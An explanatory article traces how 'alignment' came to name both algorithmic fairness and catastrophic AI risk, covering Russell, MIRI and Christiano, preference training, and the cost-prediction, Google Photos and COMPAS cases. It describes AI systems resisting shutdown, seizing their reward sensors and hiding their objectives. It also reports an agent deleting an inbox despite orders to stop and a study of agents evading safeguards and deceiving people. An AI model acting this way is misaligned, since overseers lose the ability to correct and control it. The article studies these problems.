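# How the word alignment came to cover both algorithmic fairness and catastrophic AI risk

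## What are algorithmic fairness, catastrophic AI risk and alignment?

In artificial intelligence, alignment means agreement between an AI system and some standard. Around 2014 the word became a name for the problem of making very capable machines pursue what people want. Within a decade people were also using it for racial and gender bias in software, and for the manners of chatbots. The word now covers two concerns that developed largely separately. Algorithmic fairness is the study and prevention of unjust differences in how automated systems treat groups of people. Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI causes irreversible harm on the scale of civilisation. Most work on this risk addresses a scenario in which people lose control of systems they have built.

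### A skewed score and a machine that resists correction

Suppose a parole board uses a score that sorts prisoners into high and low risk of committing another crime. Among 1,000 people in each of two groups who would not reoffend, the score marks 400 as high risk in the first group and 200 in the second. Someone who would not reoffend is therefore twice as likely to be kept in prison by mistake if they belong to the first group. An overall accuracy figure can hide this difference. If the score also misses 200 out of 1,000 future offenders in the first group and 400 out of 1,000 in the second, it is right 70 percent of the time for both groups, even though most of its errors keep people in prison needlessly in the first group and release future offenders in the second.

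The usual illustration of catastrophic AI risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) retells it. A machine far more intelligent than any person is given the trivial task of making as many paperclips as possible. It could make more by turning the Earth and its inhabitants into a paperclip factory, and by preventing its overseers from interfering. Rewording the task does not obviously help. If the overseers ask for one million paperclips followed by a shutdown, the machine can never be completely certain of its count, so it gains a little by counting again, using ever more of the planet's resources.

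A system with almost any goal, not just making paperclips, has a reason to resist correction, because it can reach the goal more easily if it is still running. Burden traces this point to Steve Omohundro. The resistance is also hard to design away. Nate Soares and colleagues considered a system with a shutdown button and asked what value its designers should attach to letting someone press it. If the value is too low, the system resists. If it is too high, the system has an incentive to behave so badly that the overseers must press the button. If the designers make the system exactly indifferent, it takes large risks and forces a shutdown in all but the best outcomes. All three designs lack what researchers call corrigibility, meaning that overseers can easily correct the system. All of this reasoning assumes a machine that maximises the expected value of some quantity. Burden points out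 that people do not obviously behave like that, and that it is unclear whether a very capable AI system would.

### Who works on each

The AI ethics community consists of researchers and advocates who focus on fairness, accountability and present harms. One of its main venues is FAccT, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, which brings computer scientists together with lawyers, social scientists and humanities scholars. Its organisers observe that algorithms increasingly make or inform decisions about credit, healthcare, parole and immigration, and that they can entrench bias and hinder due process. They leave open whether institutions should hand such decisions to software at all. FAccT's program chairs (2026) received 985 submissions for the 2026 meeting and accepted 325. The largest group, 115 papers, dealt with how to evaluate AI systems. Another 40 came under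 "power and practice", and 30 under law and policy.

The AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) has a wider remit. The call for papers for the 9th conference (2026) invites work on who controls, deploys and governs AI, and on subjects ranging from labour relations to the environmental impact of computing. It lists fairness and bias, "Control, alignment, and scalable oversight of AI systems" and, separately, "Value alignment and moral decision making". Scalable oversight means supervising systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Value alignment, an older phrase than "alignment" alone, means that a machine's objective matches human values.

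The AI safety community focuses on failures of control in increasingly capable systems. Much of its discussion has taken place outside conferences, on the AI Alignment Forum, a website that the team behind the web forum LessWrong launched in 2018. The 2021 text of the site's FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, explains that the site exists because "misaligned powerful AIs may pose the greatest risk to our civilization". The founders judged that immediate publication and votes by readers would serve a young field better than journals. Only 50 to 100 members could post without review, and according to the FAQ, even professional alignment researchers might not qualify. The FAQ listed the companies DeepMind and OpenAI, along with university centres and nonprofits, among the institutions supporting alignment research.

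Governments have since begun to study AI risk too. The UK AI Security Institute, a research body in the British government's technology department, tests leading models before and after release. It describes its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, summarize the difference between the communities as one between control and justice. When a system fails, a safety researcher tends to look for a badly specified objective. An ethics researcher is more likely to ask whose interests the objective served and what past inequality the system has absorbed, and so to recommend regulation or a say for the people affected as well as technical repairs. This contrast describes each community's emphasis well, but the communities are less neatly divided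 than it implies. AIES solicits papers on control, and the UK institute studies how AI could sway people's opinions and reduce their autonomy.

### Proxy objectives and preference training

Developers can rarely specify what people care about in a form that a machine can optimise, so they give it a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real aim. For example, a service that recommends videos or articles may maximise its clickthrough rate, the share of suggestions that users click on, because clicks are easier to measure than whether users spent their time well. Maximising clicks doesn't serve the real aim when the items that attract the most clicks leave people angry or unable to stop.

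The parole score also relies on a proxy. Nobody observes every crime, so developers train such scores on recorded arrests or convictions, and arrests depend on where the police patrol as well as on what people do. In Bostrom's story, the proxy is the number of paperclips. A proxy objective can thus lead to an unfair decision or a catastrophe, which is part of the reason the word "alignment" could come to cover both, though they may need different remedies.

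Chatbots depend on a further kind of proxy. A language model starts by learning to predict the next word across a very large body of text. This pre-training gives it fluent language and a good deal of information, but no settled tendency to answer a question helpfully or to turn down a dangerous request. Preference training then adjusts the model with judgements about which answers are better. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers to the same prompt, and developers use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score r. They fit the scores so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

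1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while an answer that leads by two points has about an 88 percent chance of being preferred. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and repeated small adjustments to the language model make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can also have an AI model compare some or all of the answers.

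The score predicts what raters would approve of, which isn't necessarily what is true or beneficial. A rater may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. The raters may also differ from the product's users, in which case the model has learned the raters' preferences rather than the users'.

### Aligned: what, and to what?

Calling a chatbot "aligned" after such training is incomplete, like calling a line "parallel" without saying what it is parallel to. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, starts from this point. Alignment is a relation between two things, so anyone who uses the word needs to say what has to match and what it has to match. Many definitions specify only one of these. Burden's chapter, for example, calls a system aligned if its behaviour fits the values of a chosen party, which may be an individual,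 an organisation or all of humanity. This definition specifies that the system's behaviour has to match something, but whose values it has to match can still be answered in very different ways.

Jha and colleagues describe the word as polysemous, meaning that it has several related senses, and set out three.

| Sense | What is aligned | To what | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | The measurable behaviour of an AI system on its tasks | The intentions of its developers | A chatbot invents a reference |
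| Social judiciousness | AI systems as people use them in real settings | A moral or social standard from outside the system | A recommender deepens political polarisation |
| Takeover avoidance | What a future, highly capable system optimises for | Targets that do not lead to a takeover | A system hides its objective until nobody can interfere |

Task reliability is the simplest of them. In this sense, an AI system is aligned if it does what its makers or users want. Jha and colleagues put preference training in this category. They quote OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a language model trained with human feedback. In that paper, OpenAI's researchers observed that language models can produce "untruthful, toxic, or simply not helpful" output and concluded that such models "are not aligned with their users". Preference training doesn't quite fit this category, since toxic text can harm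 people other than the user who asked for it.

Under social judiciousness, a system is misaligned if its outputs, in the setting where people use it, create or worsen undesirable trends in society. The system being judged includes the model, the institution that runs it and the people it affects. Unrepresentative training data can cause this kind of failure, and so can a powerful actor who uses a well-made system for bad ends. A recommender that maximises clicks as its designers intended but makes its users miserable succeeds at task reliability and fails at social judiciousness. Most of algorithmic fairness belongs under this heading, although many people who work on it never call it alignment.

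Takeover avoidance is about the objectives of systems more capable than any person. The fear is that a machine might optimise for something people did not intend and have reason to conceal this while they could still stop it, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Jha and colleagues' formal definition is wider than their name for it, because a system counts as misaligned whenever it "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world". Read literally, that also includes the click-maximising recommender. The narrower entry in the table is more useful.

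Jha and colleagues accept that the list is not exhaustive, and they argue that progress in one sense can mean regress in another. Even so, the three senses help classify any use of the word, and a single organisation can use more than one. The UK AI Security Institute's general research page describes alignment as the question of how reliably AI systems "behave as intended", which is close to task reliability. The research agenda in *UK AISI's Alignment Team* is much closer to takeover avoidance, because the team focuses on systems that are not under human control and autonomously pursue a course of action that could lead to egregious harm. The Alignment Project, a research fund that the institute supports, combines the two senses. It calls for powerful systems that reliably act as people intend, and warns that without such research people may be unable to understand or control future systems.

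### Why "near-term" and "long-term" are poor labels

Writers have often called fairness the near-term problem and loss of control the long-term one. These labels were somewhat accurate when no AI system could act for long without a person operating it. They are much less accurate now that companies sell agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research", connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email inbox and told it to confirm before acting. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the agent began deleting her inbox, and that she had to run to the computer hosting it because she could not stop it from her phone. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) more cautiously lists an attempt to delete emails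 despite repeated commands to stop. Yue said the agent had lost her instruction during context compaction, the step in which software condenses a long session to fit the model's limited working memory. If she is right, this was a failure of task reliability with no hidden objective behind it, but Yue was still not in control of the agent for some minutes.

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) searched public sources for real incidents, out of concern that laboratory tests may provoke behaviour that never occurs in ordinary use. According to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, the study documented nearly 700 cases of chatbots and agents ignoring instructions, evading safeguards or deceiving people. That category is broad, and ignoring an instruction is much less serious than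 a takeover. But these cases have already happened, so a label that places loss of control in the future excludes them.

"Near-term" is no better as a label for fairness, since a biased system built into a court's or hospital's routines may do harm for decades. The time labels also don't predict who will take an interest in an incident. At an industry congress in Barcelona, Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI's social and political effects, discussed the incident with Yue's inbox and asked how anyone could delegate to such agents in a trusted way. She then asked who is responsible for the damage when a company can reply that "the algorithm did it", a question familiar from the study of biased algorithms.

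## Who first used the word alignment for AI, and what did they mean by it?

AI researchers first used the phrase "value alignment" to describe trust between one person and one machine. Shapiro and Shachter (2002), in *User-agent value alignment*, started from the principal-agent problem in economics, which arises when one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent) with different interests. A homeowner wants the highest price for a house, for example, while an estate agent on a small commission may prefer a quick sale. Economists look for incentives that bring the two parties' interests together. Shapiro and Shachter made the user the principal and a piece of technology the agent. This adds a difficulty, because the user and the technology may represent the task differently. A cleaning robot that detects only dust and obstacles cannot represent that one obstacle is an heirloom.

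Shapiro and Shachter identified conditions that must hold before a user can trust such a machine, and proved that it is always possible to create these conditions by giving a method for doing so. They also drew distinctions that let the user rank how well an agent is likely to behave. In their sense of alignment, the machine's values have to match its user's aims, so other people matter only as far as the user cares about them.

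They wrote the 2002 paper for a symposium on safe learning agents held by AAAI, the scientific society behind the AIES conference. The idea came up again at a 2004 AAAI symposium, in a paper about matching a machine's objective function to "human utility" so that the machine would provably act in its user's interests. Neither paper started a field. David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as davidad, traced the word's history in a reply to the forum question *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, and counted 18 citations of the 2002 paper. He thought it might have prompted the computer scientist Stuart Russell to use the phrase in 2014, but had no evidence for this.

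The economic framing of the 2002 paper has remained more influential than the paper itself. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) uses it to treat alignment as a question of governance, asking whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". LaCroix treats the identity of the principal as disputed, whereas the 2002 paper took the principal to be the user.

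### Stuart Russell's "value alignment"

Russell, who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, brought the phrase to a much larger audience. He had written the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig, so his colleagues could not easily dismiss him as an outsider. In November 2014, in a short piece for an online discussion of "the myth of AI", he described a machine that makes excellent decisions in pursuit of the wrong goal. Its designer gives it a utility function, which scores every outcome, and the machine chooses the actions with the highest expected score. Russell warned that the function might not match human values, which are hard to define. He also repeated Omohundro's point that a capable machine will try to keep running and to acquire resources.

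Russell then explained that if a designer's objective depends on only some of the variables a machine can affect, the machine will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose a delivery robot can divide ten units of effort between speed, s, and care, c, and that a delivery is worth s × c to the people it serves. Five units of each gives a value of 25. A robot whose utility function contains only s needs no unusual intelligence to put all ten units into speed and none into care, which reduces the value to zero.

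Russell ended the piece by proposing that AI research change its goal from pure intelligence to intelligence "provably aligned with human values". He compared this to nuclear fusion, where containment is part of the research and not a separate speciality. He added that even fairly simple machines would need a solution to "the value alignment problem" if they worked among people. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, quoted that sentence nine years later when it traced the problem to him.

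Russell returned to the subject in January 2015 in an essay for Edge, the website that had hosted the discussion. He wrote that AI researchers had treated the utility function as given from outside, so when a machine did something stupid, they blamed the function rather than the AI. He thought this was a poor excuse, since we expect people to learn what is desirable as well as how to get it. He gave two reasons for research on value alignment. One was that misaligned machines more capable than humans could cause "species-ending problems". The other, which he called "much more immediate", was that household robots and self-driving cars would need to share much of the human value system.

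Russell's preferred method was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone behave and works out what reward function would explain the behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the machine is given the reward function and works out how to behave. A robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning learns that coffee is desirable in some circumstances, without coming to want coffee itself. Russell acknowledged that people are inconsistent and weak-willed, and that their values vary by region. He proposed that the machine start out very uncertain about what people value and averse to risk, so that it would consult them at length before doing anything serious.

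Russell's approach deals with a machine's ignorance of human values better than it deals with disagreement among humans. Asked about differing values in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, he called them "an intrinsic problem" and suggested that machines might err on the side of doing nothing where values conflict. That is reasonable advice for his example in the same interview, a household robot deciding whether to cook the cat because the fridge is empty, but it is less useful to a parole board, because keeping someone in prison is also a decision.

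Russell also made the argument in a public lecture in Cambridge, which Krakovna (2015) reported in *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*. Russell's slides for a talk with the same title as the lecture, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, put a machine whose goals match those of a "nefarious subgroup" under misuse, separate from value misalignment. Russell replied to anyone who thought him a Luddite that making AI beneficial "isn't 'Ethics of AI', it's common sense!" He wanted value alignment to be part of ordinary engineering and was evidently wary of colleagues treating it as ethics.

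By January 2017, Russell's examples included software that sorts photographs. In his slides for *Provably Beneficial AI*, he repeated that "subintelligent systems" need value alignment too, and asked, "are all photo misclassification costs equal?" A developer who trains a classifier to minimise its total number of mistakes implicitly answers yes, although people may find some mistakes far worse than others. Russell doesn't mention race or sex on the slide, so this is not yet an argument about fairness. But he does apply value alignment to existing software and to a harm unrelated to loss of control.

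Not everyone who used Russell's phrase adopted his standard, which was the values of the human race. In *The Value Alignment Problem's Problem*, published in January 2017, a contributor to the political science blog Duck of Minerva described conversations with AI researchers. Those who had to explain "value-aligned AI" typically said that it meant aligned with the user's values. The contributor objected that "value" then means no more than a preference. If a landlord prefers tenants of one race, rental software that serves this preference is aligned with its user but not with humanity.

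### From "Friendly AI" to "aligned AI"

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, had been working on the dangers of superhuman AI long before Russell's piece. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called the goal "Friendly AI". The institute's papers had occasionally described an AI as aligned with human values, among other wordings. The institute changed its vocabulary in the autumn of 2014. Rob Bensinger, who worked there, later checked the drafts of its new research agenda and found that the wording was "Friendly AI" on 23 October and "aligned AI" by 20 November.

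The institute published its agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), on 23 December (MIRI, *Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014). The paper defines an aligned system as one that is smarter than humans and "reliably pursues beneficial goals". Alignment here still means agreement with human interests, as the title indicates, but the definition applies only to machines smarter than humans, which did not exist, so a household robot can be neither aligned nor misaligned in this sense.

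Bensinger recalled that the institute dropped "value" from Russell's phrase so that people would not mistake one part of the problem for the whole. The agenda supports his account, since only one of its six research topics, value learning, is about how a machine could learn what people want. Four others are about designing a machine that reliably pursues any goal at all, and the last is about machines that tolerate their programmers' mistakes.

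An example in Soares and Fallenstein's agenda shows two difficulties that would remain even if everyone agreed about values. They imagined scoring a machine by the amount of diamond in its surroundings after it has acted. Nobody disputes what diamond is, and a programmer can define it by its atomic structure. But the machine's model of the world may not be built from atoms, especially if it has discovered better physics than its programmers knew, and then somebody has to work out what in the model counts as diamond. If the machine instead maximises a reward based on its own observations, it has a reason to seize control of its sensors, since that is easier than making diamonds.

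Bensinger also objected to "value alignment" because it can suggest that humans and machines each have values and that the task is to bring the two sets together, as if in a negotiation. In ordinary speech, "values" applies more to humans, and Yudkowsky had also reserved the word for what humanity truly prefers. "Goals" was a more neutral word to use for a machine.

### Who coined it?

Bensinger recalls that Russell suggested the term to MIRI in 2014, before anyone was using it publicly. Yudkowsky has also credited Russell with coining "value alignment problem", and Paul Christiano, another researcher on AI risk, has tentatively done the same. But a forum commenter who co-hosted an event with Russell asked him about it, and reported that Russell said he had not coined the name.

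The two accounts may both be accurate. Russell could have recommended a phrase he had picked up elsewhere, since the 2002 paper shows that it already existed. He may also have understood the question differently from the person asking. Neither account is strong evidence. Bensinger was relying on memory, the denial is second-hand, and the people who credit Russell knew one another and may have been repeating a single story. The dates do not settle the matter either, because Russell's first piece appeared in the same month that the institute's drafts changed.

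The worry is much older than the word. Russell's slides quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people who cannot interfere with a machine had better be sure its purpose is the one they really desire. Shapiro and Shachter have the best claim to first using the phrase "value alignment" in AI. Russell applied it to the future of the whole field, and MIRI shortened it and made it a name for work on superhuman machines.

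### Good outcomes or good intentions

Once the shorter name was in use, people had to decide how much it covered. In *AI alignment*, an entry for the online encyclopedia Arbital that he revised until 2017, Yudkowsky (2015) defined it as research on building very advanced AI systems that lead to "good outcomes" when people run them. An early version called the subject either "value alignment theory" or "AI alignment theory". In the later text, value alignment is only the main subproblem, which is to match an AI's preferences to those of humans.

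Yudkowsky compared alignment to pointing a rocket. He disliked "control problem" because it suggested that the rocket was already heading the wrong way and someone had to wrestle with it. He objected to "AI safety" because it made good outcomes sound like an optional extra, when nobody has a separate theory of "bridge safety" for bridges that don't fall down. Russell also used the bridge comparison in his 2017 slides, noting that a civil engineer says "I design bridges" and takes for granted that they should stay up. The two men agreed that alignment belonged inside AI research but disagreed about which machines it applied to.

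The definition covers any obstacle to a good outcome from advanced AI, and even includes the debate over how fast such an AI might improve. Yudkowsky deliberately left "good" as a placeholder for ideas still in dispute. A parole score that keeps the wrong people in prison falls outside the definition because the software is not an advanced agent. Yet the entry's one-line summary refers only to making AI systems "such that running them is a good idea", and the parole score would qualify under that wording. The restriction to advanced machines came from the institute's worries, and the word itself does not require it.

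In April 2018, by contrast, Christiano wrote that an AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." This is intent alignment, which concerns the machine's motives and excludes its knowledge and skill. In Christiano's example, an assistant buys apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned, because it was trying to get H what H wanted. Better information would make it more useful but not more aligned. The agent that began deleting Summer Yue's emails might also count as aligned in this sense, if it had lost her instruction and was otherwise trying to do what she wanted.

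Christiano knew that the definition was imprecise. It is unclear what it means for software to try to do something, and he warned against assuming that a machine's motives match the objective its developers optimised. Evolution, for example, selected humans for reproductive success, but most people want other things. He also thought it hard to speak of alignment in machines with very low capabilities. A parole score does not try to do anything, so this definition does not cover it either.

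Intent alignment also leaves out the question of what H ought to want. An assistant that helps a prejudiced employer reject applicants of one race can be perfectly aligned with the employer. Christiano thought this question mattered, but he wanted a separate name for the problem of getting a machine to try to do what H wants, so that researchers could work on it without first settling moral philosophy. The definition also excludes security measures, such as locking an AI in a sealed computer, because they might prevent a machine with bad motives from doing harm but would not improve its motives.

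The computer engineer Wei Dai objected that a definition this narrow could mislead people about what was urgent. An AI that wanted to help might still damage its users' values, by giving them power faster than their moral judgement could adapt or by persuading them with compelling but wrong arguments. Wei Dai wanted "alignment" to keep its broad meaning, which MIRI had used first, because under the narrow one readers could easily mistake optimism about alignment for optimism about the whole transition to advanced AI. Wei Dai was happy to call Christiano's problem "AI motivation", a name that came from Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley.

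Shah defended separating motivation from competence. He argued that a machine trying to do what people want may make mistakes, but is much less likely to cause human extinction than one that is not trying. Christiano replied to Wei Dai that nearly everything people called alignment in practice was about pointing an AI in the right direction, so the narrow problem should keep the name and the broad one could be called "beneficial AI". But he conceded that nobody should use a definition to slip in a judgement about which research matters, and he regretted citing the lesser urgency of other problems as a reason for his own definition. Wei Dai was right about the risk of confusion. People went on using the word both ways, so someone who reads that alignment is going well still needs to ask which kind is meant.

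### How the short form spread

Christiano himself adopted the word late. In February 2016 he still called his blog "AI control", describing it in *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*. That November, his *AI "safety" vs "control" vs "alignment"* (2016) treated the three terms as names for progressively more specific problems. The most specific, alignment, meant building AI systems that share human preferences. In 2017, after an email exchange in which Bensinger objected to "control" and suggested "AI alignment", Christiano began using "alignment" instead for the problem he had been calling control. By 2018 the blog was called "AI Alignment".

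Two days after Christiano published his definition, Shah sent the first issue of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of new research, to himself and one test recipient. A year later it had 889 subscribers. The Alignment Forum took the name in July 2018. Davidad thinks the newsletter and the forum popularized the term. Russell moved on to other phrases, such as "provably beneficial AI" and later "the problem of control", so davidad concludes that practically every current use of "AI alignment", including those at OpenAI, DeepMind and Berkeley, descends at least partly from MIRI.

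The claim is fairly well supported for the two-word label. Bensinger's emails changed Christiano's vocabulary, and the Alignment Forum came out of LessWrong, which had grown out of Yudkowsky's writing. The qualifier "at least partly" also makes the claim hard to refute, since almost anyone who wrote about AI risk after 2015 had read something by someone at the institute.

It works less well for the meaning. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) says Shah's newsletter was incubated at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), the Berkeley centre that Russell founded. Russell was still using "value alignment" as a heading in his slides of January 2017, later than davidad's account might suggest. MIRI's website hosts slides in which Russell calls for value alignment in subintelligent systems. In a later remark quoted in *Don't call it AI alignment*, Bensinger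 called the term "alignment" good but imperfect, because it overlaps with both Russell's "value alignment" and Christiano's "intent alignment".

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, one of Russell's collaborators, and Gillian Hadfield used the short label more broadly in a paper from April 2018. Christiano's definition and Shah's first newsletter appeared the same month. The paper applied "the AI alignment problem" to the gap between the reward function a designer specifies and what the "relevant humans" actually value. Like Shapiro and Shachter, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compared it to the problem of a principal and an agent. Their relevant humans included the designer, the user and "others affected by the agent's behavior", and their definition didn't require the agent to be smarter than a person. It therefore covers the harm to a prisoner who is given a mistaken risk score. They took the paper to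 AIES in 2019, where many in the audience worked on that kind of harm.

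## Is a biased algorithm a misaligned one?

A risk score that keeps the wrong people in prison is misaligned by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's definition. This suggests an argument for treating bias and loss of control as one technical problem. In both, a system optimises a proxy objective even where the proxy departs from what people want, and people are harmed. If this is right, a biased hospital algorithm and a machine that turns the planet into paperclips differ mainly in capability.

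Russell connects the two. In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), he argues that nobody can include and correctly weight every goal, exception and caveat in a reward function, and that the omissions become more dangerous as machines become more intelligent. If he is right, biased software is an early, mild case of a worsening problem, and better ways of specifying objectives should help with both. The writer Brian Christian based a popular book on such cases. Only some well-known cases of bias fit the argument closely.

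### A health programme that predicted costs

Many American hospitals have programs that offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex illnesses. Places in these programs are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one widely used product. Outside researchers can usually see only what such software does, because companies keep the details secret. Obermeyer and colleagues also had the product's inputs, its objective and the patients' later medical records.

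The researchers compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

The score predicted cost almost equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions. All of them had insurance, but poorer patients may find it harder to travel or take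 time off work, and Obermeyer and colleagues cite evidence of distrust and of doctors' differing perceptions of Black patients. An accurate prediction of spending therefore underestimates the needs of people on whom hospitals spend less than on equally sick patients.

The study's best-known figures come from a simulation in which Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically put forward rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation measures the size of the gap, but no hospital could have chosen patients this way, because the swaps relied on illnesses recorded after the algorithm made its prediction.

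A second experiment is better evidence about the proxy. The researchers trained three new algorithms on the same patients in the same way, changing only what each one predicted. They then looked at the patients each algorithm placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Quantity predicted | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
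|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients and captured more of the illness and less of the spending. The manufacturer then repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that, at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When it worked with the researchers to predict a combined index of health and cost, the excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758.

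This strongly supports the shared-structure argument. When the developers changed the objective but kept the data and the training method, most of the measured bias went away. Doctors' oversight had achieved much less. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3 percent expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

Even so, someone had to decide what the programme was for. One of its aims was to reduce costs, so predicting cost was a reasonable choice, and a manager who cared only about the budget might call the original algorithm aligned. Obermeyer and colleagues judged it by illness because its stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs. Software can help compare possible proxies. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes one such tool, AEquity, which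 its developers tested on the same problem using the records of only 1,024 patients. But AEquity selected from outcomes that people had already proposed, such as total cost and chronic conditions.

### A photo label and the cost of a mistake

In 2015 Jacky Alciné, a programmer in Brooklyn, found that Google Photos had put pictures of him and a friend, both Black, under the heading "Gorillas" (CBS News, *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*). In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) blames the loss function, the measure of error that training minimizes. He thinks it "almost certain" that Google's gave every mistake the same weight, so calling a person a gorilla counted as no worse than confusing two breeds of terrier. This is an inference, and Russell acknowledges that exactly how the error occurred is unclear.

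Suppose the software assigns a 60 percent probability that a photo shows a gorilla and a 40 percent probability that it shows a person. If either mistake carries a penalty of 1, the expected penalty is 0.4 for the label "gorilla" and 0.6 for "person", so the software chooses "gorilla". Now suppose the penalty for calling a person a gorilla is 1,000. The software is no better at recognising faces, but the expected penalty for "gorilla" rises to 400, so it chooses "person". It would now choose "gorilla" only if the probability of a gorilla were above about 99.9 percent.

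Nobody could write down the cost of every labeling mistake in advance. With 1,000 labels, there are 999,000 ways to mistake one thing for another. Russell would have the software treat the costs as uncertain, ask its designers about some of them, and refuse to label a picture when a mistake might be serious. He recommends the same caution for superintelligent machines. If one method can prevent both an insulting label and a disaster, the two problems plausibly have something in common.

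But the loss function was probably only part of the problem. According to Business 2 Community, Google engineer Yonatan Zunger said the company was working on "words to be careful about in photos of people" and on better recognition of dark-skinned faces. As Russell argues, the choice of words depends on how bad each error is considered to be. Recognising faces is a matter of skill, though, and a system that recognised Black people reliably would rarely have made this mistake even if its loss function treated all errors as equally bad.

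Google's immediate solution was to remove the label. The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) found that the app still avoided it eight years later. Removing the label amounts to setting an infinite penalty for using one word. This prevents the insult even if the software is no better at recognizing faces, but people can no longer search for their pictures of gorillas.

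### The dispute over COMPAS

Few people would defend the gorilla label, or a health programme that overlooks sicker patients. People disagree more about COMPAS, a score sold by the company Northpointe that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 ProPublica journalists examined its use in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that it was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a high-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely to have received a low-risk score.

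Northpointe replied that a high-risk score meant the same thing for both groups, since about the same proportion of high-risk defendants reoffended in each. This property is called predictive parity. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants to show that both sides had their facts right. The explanation is an identity that holds for any method of sorting people into high and low risk:

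FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- **p** is the base rate, the proportion of a group who reoffend.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the proportion of people marked high risk who reoffend.
- **FNR**, the false negative rate, is the proportion of reoffenders whom the score marks low risk.
- **FPR**, the false positive rate, is the proportion of people who do not reoffend but whom the score marks high risk.

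Suppose a risk score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people reoffend and the score marks 350 of them as high risk. Those 350 are 60 percent of everyone marked high risk, so the score also marks about 233 of the 500 people who will not reoffend, a false positive rate of about 0.47. In the second group the base rate is 0.3, and the score marks 210 of the 300 reoffenders and 140 of the other 700 people, a false positive rate of 0.20. A high-risk score is equally reliable in both groups, but a person who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to get one in the group with the higher base rate.

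In the Broward County data, the recorded rate of reoffending was 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. If COMPAS had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for both groups, this difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended, which widened the gap.

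Equalising false positive rates requires giving up something else. One option in the example is to keep the PPV at 0.6 and mark fewer people high risk in the group with the higher base rate, until its false positive rate is also 0.20. The score would then miss 70 percent of that group's reoffenders, against 30 percent in the other group. Chouldechova calculated that COMPAS would need a false negative rate of around 0.7 for Black defendants to equalise false positive rates this way. The other option is to equalise both error rates and let the PPV differ. A high-risk score would then mean a 78 percent chance of reoffending in the group with the higher base rate and a 60 percent chance in the other.

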